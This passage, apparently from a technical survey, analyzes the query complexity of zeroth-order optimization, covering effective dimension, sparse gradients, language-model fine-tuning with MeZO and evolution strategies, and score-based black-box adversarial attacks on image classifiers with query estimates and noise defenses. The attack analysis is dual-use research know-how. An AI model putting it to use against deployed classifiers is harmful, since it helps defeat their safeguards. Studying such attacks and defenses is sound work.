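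The original image may even be stationary already. Suppose there are two labels, the network computes a number z whose gradient has length 1, and the reported probability of the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 10, the difference between the two probabilities has a gradient of length 2p(1 − p), or about 0.00009. This is below ε = 0.01, so the image already meets the method's target, although the classifier is almost certain of the correct label. If the attacker recovers z from the probability and minimizes z instead, the gradient has length 1. Both objectives change sign at the same images, so rescaling the scores can change which points are stationary without changing which images fool the classifier.

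If f is L-smooth and its gradient at a point has norm at most ε, then f can fall by at most εr + Lr²/2 within distance r of that point. With f = 1 at the point, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, f stays positive within a distance of 1.40, so no image in that range has the wrong label. An attacker at that point has to move farther away or start again elsewhere.

Conversely, an attack can succeed without coming near a stationary point. A linear function with a nonzero slope has no stationary points, but moving against its gradient eventually makes it negative. An attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, which takes one query to check, so the lower bounds for finding stationary points don't directly limit attacks.

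Limits on the perturbation also complicate the problem, because the best allowed image often lies on the boundary of the allowed region, where the gradient can still be large. *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* points out that the goal used in the lower bound on a ball does not account for the boundary.

That 2026 paper also describes earlier work that replaces the gradient with a projected gradient, which measures how far a step moves the point after the method returns it to the allowed region.

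Without such limits, the descent inequality still guarantees that the random method will eventually either bring f below zero or reach a point where the gradient is shorter than some threshold γ. Until then, each step lowers f by at least γ²/(2(d + 2)L) on average, so the expected number of steps is at most 2(d + 2)LΔ/γ². If the gradient is longer than γ wherever f is positive, this bound applies to the expected number of steps needed to change the label. Otherwise, the method may stall at an image that the classifier still labels correctly.

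## When does the cost depend on fewer than d dimensions?

The lower bounds so far apply to the worst function in each class, which has slope or curvature in many directions that the method has to find. Real functions often have more structure. A much smaller number can replace d if the function curves in only a few directions, if most of its partial derivatives are zero, or if a small subspace containing most of the gradient is already known.

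### Curvature in few directions

The one-step inequality for smooth functions uses the maximum curvature L for every direction. It therefore applies L to the full length of the random estimate, which is about √d times longer than the gradient. But moving perpendicular to the gradient doesn't increase the function in directions where it is flat.

We can account for this with a symmetric matrix H that limits the curvature in each direction separately:

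f(x + v) ≤ f(x) + ⟨g, v⟩ + ½vᵀHv for every v.

For a convex quadratic function, H can be the Hessian itself. Assume no eigenvalue of H exceeds L. The random method moves by v = −h⟨g, u⟩u, so the last term becomes (h²/2)⟨g, u⟩²uᵀHu, and we need its mean.

Rotate the axes so that H is diagonal, with eigenvalues c₁, …, c_d. Then

⟨g, u⟩² uᵀHu = (g₁u₁ + … + g_du_d)² (c₁u₁² + … + c_du_d²).

When we expand the square, products such as g₁g₂u₁u₂ contribute nothing on average, because u₁ is as likely to be positive as negative. This leaves the terms g_i²c_ju_i²u_j². The mean of u_i²u_j² is 1 if i and j differ and 3 if they are equal. Every pair therefore contributes g_i²c_j, and the pairs with i = j contribute a further 2g_i²c_i. The total is

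E[⟨g, u⟩² uᵀHu] = ‖g‖² tr(H) + 2gᵀHg,

where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. Since gᵀHg is at most L‖g‖², we get

E f(x − hĝ) ≤ f(x) − h‖g‖² + (L/2)h²(tr(H)/L + 2)‖g‖².

The only change is that tr(H)/L, the effective dimension, replaces d. This ratio equals d if every eigenvalue of H is L, and is smaller otherwise. With the best step size, 1/(tr(H) + 2L), the method needs at most (tr(H)/L + 2) times as many steps as the bound for gradient descent.

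The table shows this factor for three million variables.

| Eigenvalues of H, for i = 1, …, d | Factor tr(H)/L + 2 |
|---|---|
| All equal to L | 3,000,002 |
| L/√i | 3,465 |
| Ten equal to L, the rest L/1,000 | 3,012 |
| L/i | 17.5 |
| L/i² | 3.6 |

With eigenvalues L/i, L = Δ = 1 and a target gradient length of 0.1, the bound is about 3,500 steps instead of 600 million. Gradient descent needs 200. The method can take much longer steps than before because most of the sideways movement is along directions where f barely curves. The gradient estimate is no more accurate and is still nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

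In the third row, only ten directions curve strongly, but the weak curvature in all the others adds 3,000 to the effective dimension. The effective dimension can therefore be large even when a plot shows nearly all eigenvalues close to zero.

The method needs only an estimate of the trace to set the step size, not the directions in which the function curves. The guarantee fails if the estimate is too low, because the steps may be too long, and an overestimate makes the method slower than necessary.

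### Theorems that replace d

*Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to Nesterov's random method on quadratic functions. With step size 1/(12 tr(H)), each step multiplies the bound on the expected error by 1 − λ/(24 tr(H)), apart from the effect of finite differences. The method therefore needs on the order of (tr(H)/λ) log(1/ε) steps instead of (dL/λ) log(1/ε).

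For linear regression with squared error, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the data vectors. If every data vector has length one, the trace is 1 for any d, so the bound depends on λ but not on d. Even so, the random method isn't always competitive with gradient descent. If the data vectors are spread evenly over all directions, L is only 1/d, so the effective dimension is still d.

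For an accelerated method on quadratic functions, Yue and colleagues replaced d√L with the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues. For eigenvalues L/i and three million variables, this sum is about 3,500√L, nearly 900 times smaller than d√L. But the theorem's constant is 57,600, compared with 24 for the simple method. With these constants, the accelerated method's guarantee for this spectrum is about 300 times worse.

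Their result for general convex functions requires a Lipschitz Hessian and a more complicated algorithm. With other constants fixed, it still has a term of order d/ε^(2/7), compared with d/√ε for Nesterov's accelerated method. For ε = 0.01, this is 3.7d instead of 10d.

Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, proved upper and lower bounds for nonconvex functions with exact values. Write E for the effective dimension and N for LΔ/ε², the order of the number of steps that gradient descent needs. Their method uses the ordinary Gaussian two-point estimator but accepts a step only if it lowers f. It needs at most

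12EN + 26N + 3

queries. Only positive curvature counts towards E, and only at points where f is below its starting value. No randomized method can improve on order EN when EN is at most d. This is consistent with Xia and Yuan's lower bound of order dN, because the upper bound implies that their hard functions must have an effective dimension of order d.

Deterministic methods benefit much less from low effective dimension. In the worst case, they need about d queries to find each new direction in which f slopes. Suppose that a method has found m perpendicular directions with curvatures c₁, …, c_m and has descended along each from a slope of at least ε. Descending along the i-th direction lowers f by at least ε²/(2c_i). The curvatures add up to at most LE, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total decrease is at least m²ε²/(2LE). The total decrease cannot exceed Δ, so m is at most √(2EN).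 Peng and colleagues proved that deterministic methods need on the order of d · min(N, √(EN)) queries, up to a logarithmic factor, when EN is at most d.

With three million variables, eigenvalues L/i and N = 100, the randomized bound is about 21,000 queries. The deterministic query count is on the order of 120 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. In an experiment with 100,000 variables and an effective dimension of 4, the two-point method reached the target after 38 queries, while coordinate finite differences took 600,001.

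Fixing the random seed in advance also makes a method deterministic. Peng and colleagues built functions that do not curve in any direction that such a run probes, and the run never reached the target. Runs with fresh seeds reached it at least 17 times out of 20.

### Do language models have a low effective dimension?

Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a specific task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* assumed that, near each point the method visits, a matrix with a small ratio of trace to largest eigenvalue bounds the Hessian. Under this assumption, MeZO's guaranteed progress per step depends on this ratio instead of the number of parameters.

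The experiments fit this explanation. On OPT-13B, MeZO ran for 20,000 steps and ordinary fine-tuning for 625. That is 32 times as many steps, whereas the worst-case factor would be 13 billion. MeZO's accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning's, or better, on 7 of 11 tasks. The factor of 32 is not a measured slowdown, because both step counts were fixed budgets and the ordinary runs used a different optimizer. Training far fewer parameters didn't make MeZO much faster, which is what one would expect if the number of steps needed depends on curvature instead of d.

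Measuring the ratio for a large model required too much computation, so the paper relied on studies of smaller networks, which found that most Hessian eigenvalues were close to zero, with a few large outliers. The paper treats the number of outliers as an upper bound on the ratio, but this is correct only if the remaining eigenvalues add almost nothing. *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar concentration at zero for an image classifier, which leaves the same uncertainty about how much the small eigenvalues add.

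Peng and colleagues measured the local effective dimension more directly. While MeZO fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, their upper confidence bound on this dimension stayed below 15,000, more than 8,000 times smaller than d. The bound is still much larger than 32, so the measurement alone does not explain why MeZO needs so few steps.

Evolution strategies offer further evidence. At each update, these methods test many randomly perturbed copies of a model and average the perturbations, weighted by how well each copy scores. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters using only 30 perturbations per update. By their calculation, each update moves the model about 15,000 times farther sideways than along the gradient. In a quadratic model, the sideways movement lowers the expected gain by

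α²tr(Q)/(2N_p),

where α is the step size, Q measures the downward curvature of the score and N_p is the number of perturbations. The loss again depends on the trace. In their tests, the improvement per update stopped growing at about 30 perturbations, which suggests that the loss was already small.

They also found that the model kept improving even when all 30 perturbed copies scored worse than the current model. The same calculation explains why. Curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, so subtracting the average score removes this loss. The remaining differences still show which directions are better.

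*Hyper-ES* (2026) disputes that direct evolution strategies work well at this scale, calling them "ineffective and unstable" because random perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the best direction. However, random perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the best direction for every function in high dimension, including those with eigenvalues L/i², for which the random method needs fewer than four times as many steps as gradient descent. The angle therefore doesn't show whether the method is effective, but instability from sideways drift is a real problem. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, observed that scores often rise to a peak and then fall. They attribute the fall to drift accumulating along many weakly curved directions, although they did not measure the Hessian's eigenvalues.

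A different explanation is based on the model's outputs instead of its parameters. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, showed that an update with enough random directions changes the outputs in nearly the same way as a gradient step. The number of directions needed depends on the number of outputs, not on d. This result is less helpful for MeZO, which uses one direction per step. In a test on a small image classifier, an error of about 34 percent remained with 125 directions, even for a pair of similar digits.

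These findings may not extend beyond fine-tuning. MeZO worked only when the task included a suitable text prompt, which keeps the task close to the model's original training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch requires many perturbations per update and concluded that two-point methods are unsuitable for it. All these measurements also concern a network's parameters, so they do not show how its scores curve as the pixels of an image change.

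### A distance limit can bring back d

A linear function has no curvature, so its effective dimension is zero. But if its slope has a random direction, finding a good point in a ball still takes on the order of d exact function values, by the earlier argument for linear functions. The one-step inequality gives no useful guarantee here because it requires that the method be free to move any distance.

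When x must stay within a ball of radius R, sideways movement uses up some of the allowed distance. We can approximate this limit with a penalty (c/2)‖x‖². For a linear function with slope G, choosing c = G/R puts the minimizer of the penalized function at distance R. The penalty adds G/R to each of the Hessian's d eigenvalues, so the trace becomes dG/R and the effective dimension is d again. This matters to an attacker who must keep the change to an image small.

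The same reasoning explains why Duchi and colleagues could use linear functions to prove their lower bound for noisy pairs. Linear functions have no curvature, but this does not make the problem easier because the region in their proof is a ball.

### Sparse gradients

If only s of the d partial derivatives are nonzero, measuring them one at a time wastes almost every query on a zero. It is better to change all the variables at once, each by +μ or −μ at random. If z is the vector of signs and g is the gradient, the finite difference approximates ⟨z, g⟩, the slope along z.

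Suppose that only g_j is nonzero. Every slope is then g_j or −g_j, depending on the sign that variable j received. Any other given variable has probability 2/2^m of receiving the same sequence of signs, or its exact opposite, over m measurements. With three million variables and 30 measurements, the chance that any wrong variable fits the slopes is below 0.6 percent. Including the shared query at x, this takes 31 queries, compared with 3,000,001 to measure the slope along each variable separately.

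For more nonzero entries, multiply each slope by its sign vector and average the results. Entry j of this average is g_j plus contributions from the other entries with random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the probability that these contributions exceed t in absolute value is at most

2 exp(−mt²/(2‖g‖²)).

If the s nonzero entries have equal magnitude, each has magnitude ‖g‖/√s. Setting t to half of this separates them from the zeros. The probability of a mistake anywhere among the d entries is then at most 2d exp(−m/(8s)), which is below p if

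m ≥ 8s log(2d/p).

For s = 100, d = 3,000,000 and p = 0.01, this gives about 16,200 measurements, about 185 times fewer than one per variable. If the function values are exact and μ is small, the method can solve for the 100 entries almost exactly and take a full gradient step.

When the gradient's entries have different sizes, the large ones can make the small ones hard to detect. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) uses the CoSaMP algorithm, which estimates the largest entries, subtracts their effect from the measurements and repeats. The paper also covers gradients that are only approximately sparse. *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization in High Dimensions* (Wang, 2017) proposes two methods for noisy function values. One selects a small set of important variables and optimizes only those. The other estimates sparse gradients with the Lasso, a regression method that penalizes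 the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and uses the estimates in mirror descent.

The ordinary random method can also benefit from sparsity without identifying the nonzero entries. *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) analyzes this method when every gradient has at most s nonzero entries. For exact values, the trace bound explains the benefit. Where a partial derivative stays at zero, the corresponding row of the Hessian is also zero. The Hessian of an L-smooth function with these sparse gradients therefore has at most s nonzero rows at almost every point, so its trace is at most sL. Recovering the nonzero entries still helps when there is a distance limit, because it gives the direction of the gradient without the sideways movement.

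Recovery requires a rough estimate of s and coordinates in which the gradient is sparse. Rotating the axes can make a sparse gradient dense, while the trace stays the same. If all three million entries have equal magnitude, any 100 of them contain 1/30,000 of the gradient's squared length. With 16,200 measurements, the random contributions to the estimate of each entry are about 14 times larger than the entry, so the method selects variables almost arbitrarily. A practical safeguard is to check whether the recovered gradient predicts the slopes along new directions. An adaptive version of ZORO uses an error tolerance to set the number of measurements.

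The evidence that gradients are sparse depends on the application. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* found highly compressible gradients both in an adversarial attack designed to change few pixels and in most random samples from a rotated quadratic function. These results don't show that gradients are sparse in attacks that may change every pixel slightly.

Most of the lower bounds are unaffected because their hidden slopes are dense. For example, the linear functions with d hidden signs have d partial derivatives of equal size. The objective in the ℓ1-ball bound of Duchi and colleagues has only one nonzero partial derivative, but the gradient of each random sample has noise in all d entries. A measurement that changes every variable picks up noise from all of them, about √d times as much as a measurement that changes one variable. Sparsity of the average function is therefore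 not enough if the noise is dense and grows with the length of the probe.

### A known subspace

Suppose that the method knows a subspace with r dimensions, and let q be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies inside it. If the method draws its random directions only from this subspace, the function effectively has r variables and a gradient with squared length q‖g‖². The one-step calculation then guarantees an average decrease of

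q‖g‖²/(2(r + 2)L).

The method therefore needs (r + 2)/q times as many steps as gradient descent, provided the subspace captures at least this share at every step. If H bounds the curvature, the trace of H within the subspace, divided by L, can replace r. The next table gives examples for three million variables.

| Dimension r | Share q | Factor (r + 2)/q |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 100% | 3,000,002 |
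| 10,000 | 50% | 20,004 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,000,200 |
| 10,000 | 1/300, the average for a random subspace | 3,000,600 |
| 100 | 1% | 10,200 |

A small subspace can help even if it misses 99 percent of the gradient. A random r-dimensional subspace doesn't improve this bound, because on average it captures only r/d of the gradient.

A fixed subspace may also stop capturing the gradient. On f(x) = L‖x − c‖²/2, if the subspace contains half of the gradient's squared length at the start, the method can remove half of the initial error. The remaining gradient is then perpendicular to the subspace, so q is zero and the method needs a new subspace to make further progress.

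*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting only a small number of combinations of the parameters can work almost as well as full fine-tuning. This shows that good solutions exist in low-dimensional subspaces, but not that those subspaces contain most of the gradient.

Other methods construct the subspace from data. *ZO-Act* (2026) derives it from the network's activations, which are available without backpropagation. A larger subspace can contain more of the useful update, but it increases the variance of the random estimate. On the two language models the paper tested, the smallest subspace, of rank one, gave the best accuracy. *Hyper-ES* builds its search space from descent directions, so it needs a source of them.

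Sholokhov and Rogozin (2026), in *Parameter-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization with Ellipsoidal Sampling*, studied noisy convex functions whose gradients lie entirely in a known subspace. Their method also takes a matrix that describes how far to probe in each direction. Up to logarithmic factors, they bound the number of queries by order

(r²κ + d*)G²R²/ε²,

where κ ≥ 1 is the ratio of the matrix's largest to its smallest nonzero eigenvalue and d* is its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue. The advantage is that the method does not need G or the number of steps in advance. But the r² is larger than necessary if G is known. Shamir's method, confined to the same subspace, needs only order rG²R²/ε² pairs. With three million variables, r² already exceeds d when r is above 1,732.

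The lower bound for noisy pairs still applies inside the subspace, with r in place of d. It allows far fewer than dG²R²/ε² queries because the method does not have to search the other d − r dimensions.

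## How many queries do the bounds predict for an attack on a million-pixel image?

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 variables. Many classifiers for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, take images of 224 by 224 pixels.

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of white-box steps by d. If a white-box attack takes ten gradient steps, finite differences can replace the gradients with 10(d + 1) queries. The table also gives the lower and upper bounds of Duchi and colleagues for an attacker who wants a near-optimal perturbation, using shared-noise pairs and an allowed error of ε = 0.01GR.

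| Image | d | Ten gradients by finite differences, queries | Pairs, lower bound | Pairs, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 30,730 | 53,000 | 123 million |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 1.5 million | 2.6 million | 6 billion |
| One million pixels | 3,000,000 | 30 million | 52 million | 120 billion |

Real attacks need far fewer queries than the bounds predict. Published attacks on images of 224 by 224 pixels usually succeed after several hundred to a few tens of thousands of queries.

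### Why the forecasts are too high

The bounds for pairs assume noisy samples, but a classifier that always returns the same scores for the same image gives exact values. On a linear function with slope G, an error of 0.01GR means achieving 99 percent of the largest possible decrease. For three million variables, this takes about 2.9 million queries with exact values and at least 52 million pairs with noisy ones.

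The requirement of a nearly optimal point matters more, because an attack can stop well before reaching one. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that an attack ends as soon as the margin f, the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, is negative. If the margin is 5 and the best allowed perturbation would lower it by 100, the attacker needs just over 5 percent of the possible decrease.

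### How much of the gradient does an attacker need?

Suppose f is linear near the image x, with gradient g. A white-box attacker moves against g and reaches the decision boundary, where f = 0, at distance r = f(x)/‖g‖. A score-based attacker can measure the slopes along m random perpendicular directions with m + 1 queries. These slopes give the projection of g onto the m-dimensional subspace spanned by those directions, and the projection has length about √(m/d)‖g‖. Moving a given distance against the projection lowers f by about √(m/d) times as much as moving the same distance against g.

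| Share of the white-box decrease | Distance to the boundary | Slopes, d = 3,072 | Slopes, d = 150,528 | Slopes, d = 3,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2r | 768 | 37,632 | 750,000 |
| 5% | 20r | 8 | 376 | 7,500 |
| 1% | 100r | 1 | 15 | 300 |

If the attacker knows nothing about the direction of g, no choice of queries does better on average, by the earlier argument for linear functions. The number of slopes needed to reach any fixed share still grows in proportion to d, but the constant can be tiny. For example, an attacker who can tolerate a perturbation 20 times longer than necessary needs one slope for every 400 variables.

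*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies the same geometry under the name "semi-random noise". It considers a random m-dimensional subspace and the shortest perturbation inside it that changes the label. For a linear classifier, the length of this perturbation is close to √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. With two labels and m of at least 250, the paper's constants imply that the length is within about 15 percent of this value with at least 90 percent probability. Restricting the perturbation to a random subspace with 1 percent of the dimensions therefore makes it only about ten times longer.

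Tests of the formula on four neural networks, with 1,000 images for each, found that the average perturbation length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for subspaces down to d/100 dimensions. On the two ImageNet networks, it exceeded the prediction by at most 4 percent. The tests used access to the networks to find the perturbations, so they support the geometry but not a particular query count. They also stop well short of the 1-to-10,000 ratio of 300 slopes out of three million.

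The result may not hold for small m if the boundary is curved. The perturbation has length r√(d/m) and runs almost parallel to the boundary, so even a slight bend can move the boundary out of reach. A boundary that curves like a sphere of radius ρ bends away by roughly r²d/(2mρ) over that length. This must be small compared with r, so ρ must be much larger than rd/m. For curved boundaries, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires ρ to be at least 5rd/m, leaving aside a constant that is close to one for large m. With three million slopes in total, the radius must therefore be at least 2,000 times the distance to the boundary for 7,500 slopes, and 50,000 times for 300. Plots of two-dimensional sections showed very flat boundaries between pairs of labels, but Fawzi and colleagues did not measure the curvature in all directions.

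### A limit on each pixel can remove d

Many attacks limit the change to each colour value instead of the total length of the perturbation. Let b be this limit, on a scale where intensities run from 0 to 1. Changing all d values by b gives a perturbation of length b√d, so the Euclidean budget grows with the size of the image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) used this scaling to compare attacks on images of different sizes, because it keeps the ratio of the image's Euclidean length to the perturbation's constant.

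With m slopes, the attacker needs a perturbation of length r√(d/m). It fits the budget if

r√(d/m) ≤ b√d, or m ≥ (r/b)².

The predicted number of queries doesn't depend on dimension, because two equally strong effects cancel. A larger image has more directions in which the gradient could point, but it also allows a longer perturbation.

This calculation limits only the average size of the changes, so some would exceed b. A slightly different attack keeps every change within b. The attacker submits m images, each of which raises or lowers every colour value by b at random. If z is the vector of random signs for an image, the margin changes by b⟨g, z⟩. The attacker multiplies each margin change by that image's z and adds up the results. Entry j of the sum is mbg_j plus interference from the other entries of g, and this interference has a standard deviation of about √m·b‖g‖. The sign of entry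 j therefore matches the sign of g_j slightly more often than half the time. To make the final image, the attacker moves every colour value by b in the direction opposite to its estimated sign.

When m is much smaller than d and no single entry dominates the gradient, the expected decrease in f is

b√(2m/π) · ‖g‖.

Setting this equal to f(x) = r‖g‖ gives

m = (π/2)(r/b)².

The strict limit adds a factor of about 1.6. If r = 50b, the attack needs about 3,900 images for any large enough d. With that many images, three million variables and partial derivatives of equal size, only about 51.4 percent of the estimated signs are correct. This is enough because three million small changes with a slight bias in the right direction add up.

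All of this follows from the linear model. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found good support for that model at small perturbations. Among networks trained in many different ways, the average gradient size almost determined how often an attack succeeded. But their main test allowed changes of only 0.5 percent of the pixel range, and curvature can make the linear model less accurate for larger changes.

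### Does the boundary move away as images grow?

The formula contains no d, but r may depend on d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of networks at the start of training, the Euclidean length of the gradient of a logit (a raw score before the network converts it to a probability) does not depend on the input dimension. If the margin between logits also stays the same as d grows, so do r and the number of queries.

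To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The sum of the absolute partial derivatives of the training loss grew in proportion to √d, as it does when the gradient's Euclidean length stays constant and the derivatives have similar sizes.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, weakened this growth and eventually removed it. If the sum of absolute derivatives no longer grows, the gradient's Euclidean length falls as 1/√d and the distance to the boundary grows as √d. Then (r/b)² is proportional to d, so strong adversarial training restores the factor d.

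In this experiment, enlarging the image to 256 by 256 pixels turned each original pixel into a block of 64 equal ones. If the network responds equally to all pixels in a block, an attacker can change whole blocks and search only the original 3,072 variables. Real high-resolution photographs contain additional detail, so changing whole blocks may capture less of the gradient.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) scaled real photographs and AI-generated images down to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained separate networks for each size. They used white-box attacks to find the smallest successful perturbations. For each network, they reported the mean squared change per colour value that was enough for the attack to succeed on 90 percent of the correctly classified images. For the most robust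 network at each size, this change fell by a factor of between 6 and 23 as d grew by a factor of 39.

Multiplying the mean squared change by d gives r², so r² grew by a factor of 1.7 to 7. The distance to the boundary therefore grew, but more slowly than √d. The next table converts the results for an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image network, on photographs of food. It uses b = 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

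| Pixels per side | d | Distance r for 90% of images | Predicted queries, (π/2)(r/b)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.41 | 1,100 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.49 | 1,500 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.64 | 2,600 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.91 | 5,300 |

The predicted number of queries grows fivefold while d grows 39-fold. For a million pixels, the prediction would stay at 5,300 queries if r stopped growing, reach about 12,000 if the trend continued, and reach about 33,000 if r² grew in proportion to d. The simple forecast of ten gradients was 30 million queries.

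The prediction varies greatly between networks. For an ordinary ResNet-50 that had to identify which AI system generated an image, r² fell by about 70 percent from the smallest image size to the largest, so the predicted number of queries falls too. For a ResNet-50 with adversarial training on the food photographs, (r/b)² was about 111,000 at 400 pixels per side, or 23 percent of d. At 64 pixels per side it was larger than d, which means that r exceeds b√d and even an attacker with the gradient cannot fool the network on 90 percent of the images within the limit.

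### Published query counts

ZOO (2017), one of the earliest score-based attacks, needed many queries even though it reduced the number of variables it searched. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) introduced an attack that fooled the classifier on all 100 ImageNet test images with 867 queries, 94.45 percent fewer than ZOO. ZOO therefore used about 15,600 queries, and it often failed. Three other attacks in the comparison always succeeded but took more than 1,000 queries, or more than 10,000 when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label.

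According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), the attack that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2018 uses Nesterov's gradient estimator. Other attacks use random search, keeping changes that lower the margin. One of these, Square Attack (2020), has a high success rate after a few dozen queries, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports an attack on ResNet-50 that succeeded on every ImageNet test image within 3,500 queries, although its largest change to any colour value was slightly above that of its competitors.

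*GreedyPixel* (2025) tests several attacks under similar conditions. Its own attack goes through the image pixel by pixel. At each pixel, it tries all eight ways of raising or lowering the three colour values by b, then keeps the best one if it lowers the margin. The table lists the average number of queries.

| Attack | d | Allowed change | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel by pixel | 3,072 | 4/255 per colour value | 1,997 | 100% |
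| MCG | 3,072 | 4/255 per colour value | 745 | 99.5% |
| BruSLe | 3,072 | any change to 10 pixels | 367 | 98.7% |
| Pixel by pixel | 12,288 | 4/255 per colour value | 3,259 | 100% |
| Pixel by pixel | 150,528 | 4/255 per colour value | 23,003 | 99.9% |
| GFCS, at most 20,000 queries | 150,528 | 4/255 per colour value | 12,217 | 42.2% |
| BruSLe | 150,528 | any change to 50 pixels | 913 | 98.0% |

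For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the simple forecast of 1.5 million queries is 65 times the count for the pixel-by-pixel attack and about 1,600 times the count for BruSLe. These counts don't contradict the lower bounds, because both attacks stop as soon as the model mislabels the image.

Some attacks also start with information that the bounds do not account for. MCG and GFCS use a surrogate, a different network that the attacker can inspect and whose gradients may resemble the target's. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query-based attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that the best-performing score-based attacks combined queries with a surrogate. They also found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries under many different attacks, which agrees with the role of r in the linear model.

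The pixel-by-pixel attack also uses a surrogate, but only to decide which pixels to try first, and this helps little. Trying pixels in random order instead raised the average on CIFAR-10 from 1,997 to 2,220 queries. On the larger ImageNet images, with a limit of 20,000 queries, it lowered the success rate from 60 to 55 percent. The query counts for this attack therefore mostly measure what an attacker can learn from the scores alone.

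For adversarially trained networks, the number of queries may not be the main obstacle to an attack. On CIFAR-10, with 20,000 queries per image, the pixel-by-pixel attack succeeded against one such network 16.4 percent of the time. AutoAttack, a strong white-box attack, succeeded 16.7 percent of the time with the same limit on how much each colour value could change. Access to the gradient made almost no difference, which suggests that for most of the images, no change within that limit would have made the network choose a wrong label.

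### How the count grows with resolution

In the ImageNet rows for the pixel-by-pixel attack, d grew by a factor of 12 from 64 to 224 pixels per side, and the average number of queries grew by a factor of 7. The number of queries therefore grew faster than √d, which grew by a factor of 3.5, but slower than d. This comparison covers only one attack and two sizes, and the smaller images were crops, so their content may also have differed.

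The linear model explains why this attack depends on d even under a per-pixel limit. Changing one colour value by b in the right direction lowers f by b times the size of its partial derivative. If the partial derivatives follow a bell curve, their average size is √(2/(πd)) · ‖g‖. Reaching the boundary then takes about

(r/b)√(πd/2)

colour values in random order. The attack spends eight queries on every three of them, so its cost grows as √d even if r stays fixed. It leaves most pixels untouched and uses little of the available budget, while the random-sign attack changes all of them at once.

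We can use this formula to estimate r from the published counts. At 224 pixels per side, 23,003 queries cover 2,875 pixels, or 8,626 colour values, so r is about 18b. At 64 pixels per side, the same calculation gives about 9b. The growth beyond √d would therefore come from the boundary being twice as far away. In the food photographs, r grew by a similar factor, 1.6, between 64 and 256 pixels per side.

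With r = 18b, the random-sign attack should need about 500 queries on an image with 224 pixels per side. Published attacks that change many pixels at once often need several hundred to a few thousand, so the prediction has the right order of magnitude. The check is rough because it uses an average r, although r varies widely between images, and because the published attacks also exploit structure in photographs.

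If r stays at 18b, the pixel-by-pixel attack would need about 100,000 queries on a million-pixel image, and the random-sign attack would still need about 500. If r grows as √d, they would need about 460,000 and 10,000, respectively. These predictions extrapolate by a factor of 20 in d and apply to classifiers without adversarial training.

### Classifiers that add noise to their scores

A defender can hide the exact values by adding fresh random noise to every answer. With such independent noise, the number of queries needed to find a near-optimal solution usually grows at least as fast as d². The effect on an attack again depends on the budget.

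Suppose that each returned margin has noise with standard deviation σ. The random-sign attack can use the same images as before, plus a few repeated queries of the original image. The noise adds to the interference in each entry of the sum, which raises the number of queries to

m = (π/2)(r/b)² · (1 + σ²/(b‖g‖)²).

Let s = σ/f(x) be the noise relative to the original margin. Since f(x) = r‖g‖, the formula becomes

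m = (π/2)(r/b)² · (1 + s²(r/b)²).

If the limit on each colour value and the distance r are fixed, the number of queries still doesn't depend on d, however strong the noise is. If the total length of the perturbation is fixed at B instead, then b = B/√d and (r/b)² = d(r/B)², so the number of queries is proportional to d without noise and to d² when noise dominates. The table compares the two cases.

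| Noise relative to the margin | r = 18b, any large d | B = 20r, d = 150,528 | B = 20r, d = 3,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 590 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 530 | 610 | 21,000 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 2,800 | 900,000 |
| 100% | 165,000 | 220,000 | 88 million |

In the last row, 20 times as many variables require 400 times as many queries. But the defender can't freely choose this much noise. If the noise is normally distributed and its standard deviation equals the margin, about 16 percent of the answers for the unchanged image have the wrong label. If the standard deviation is 10 percent of the margin, the noise almost never changes that image's label, though it may change the labels of images with smaller margins.

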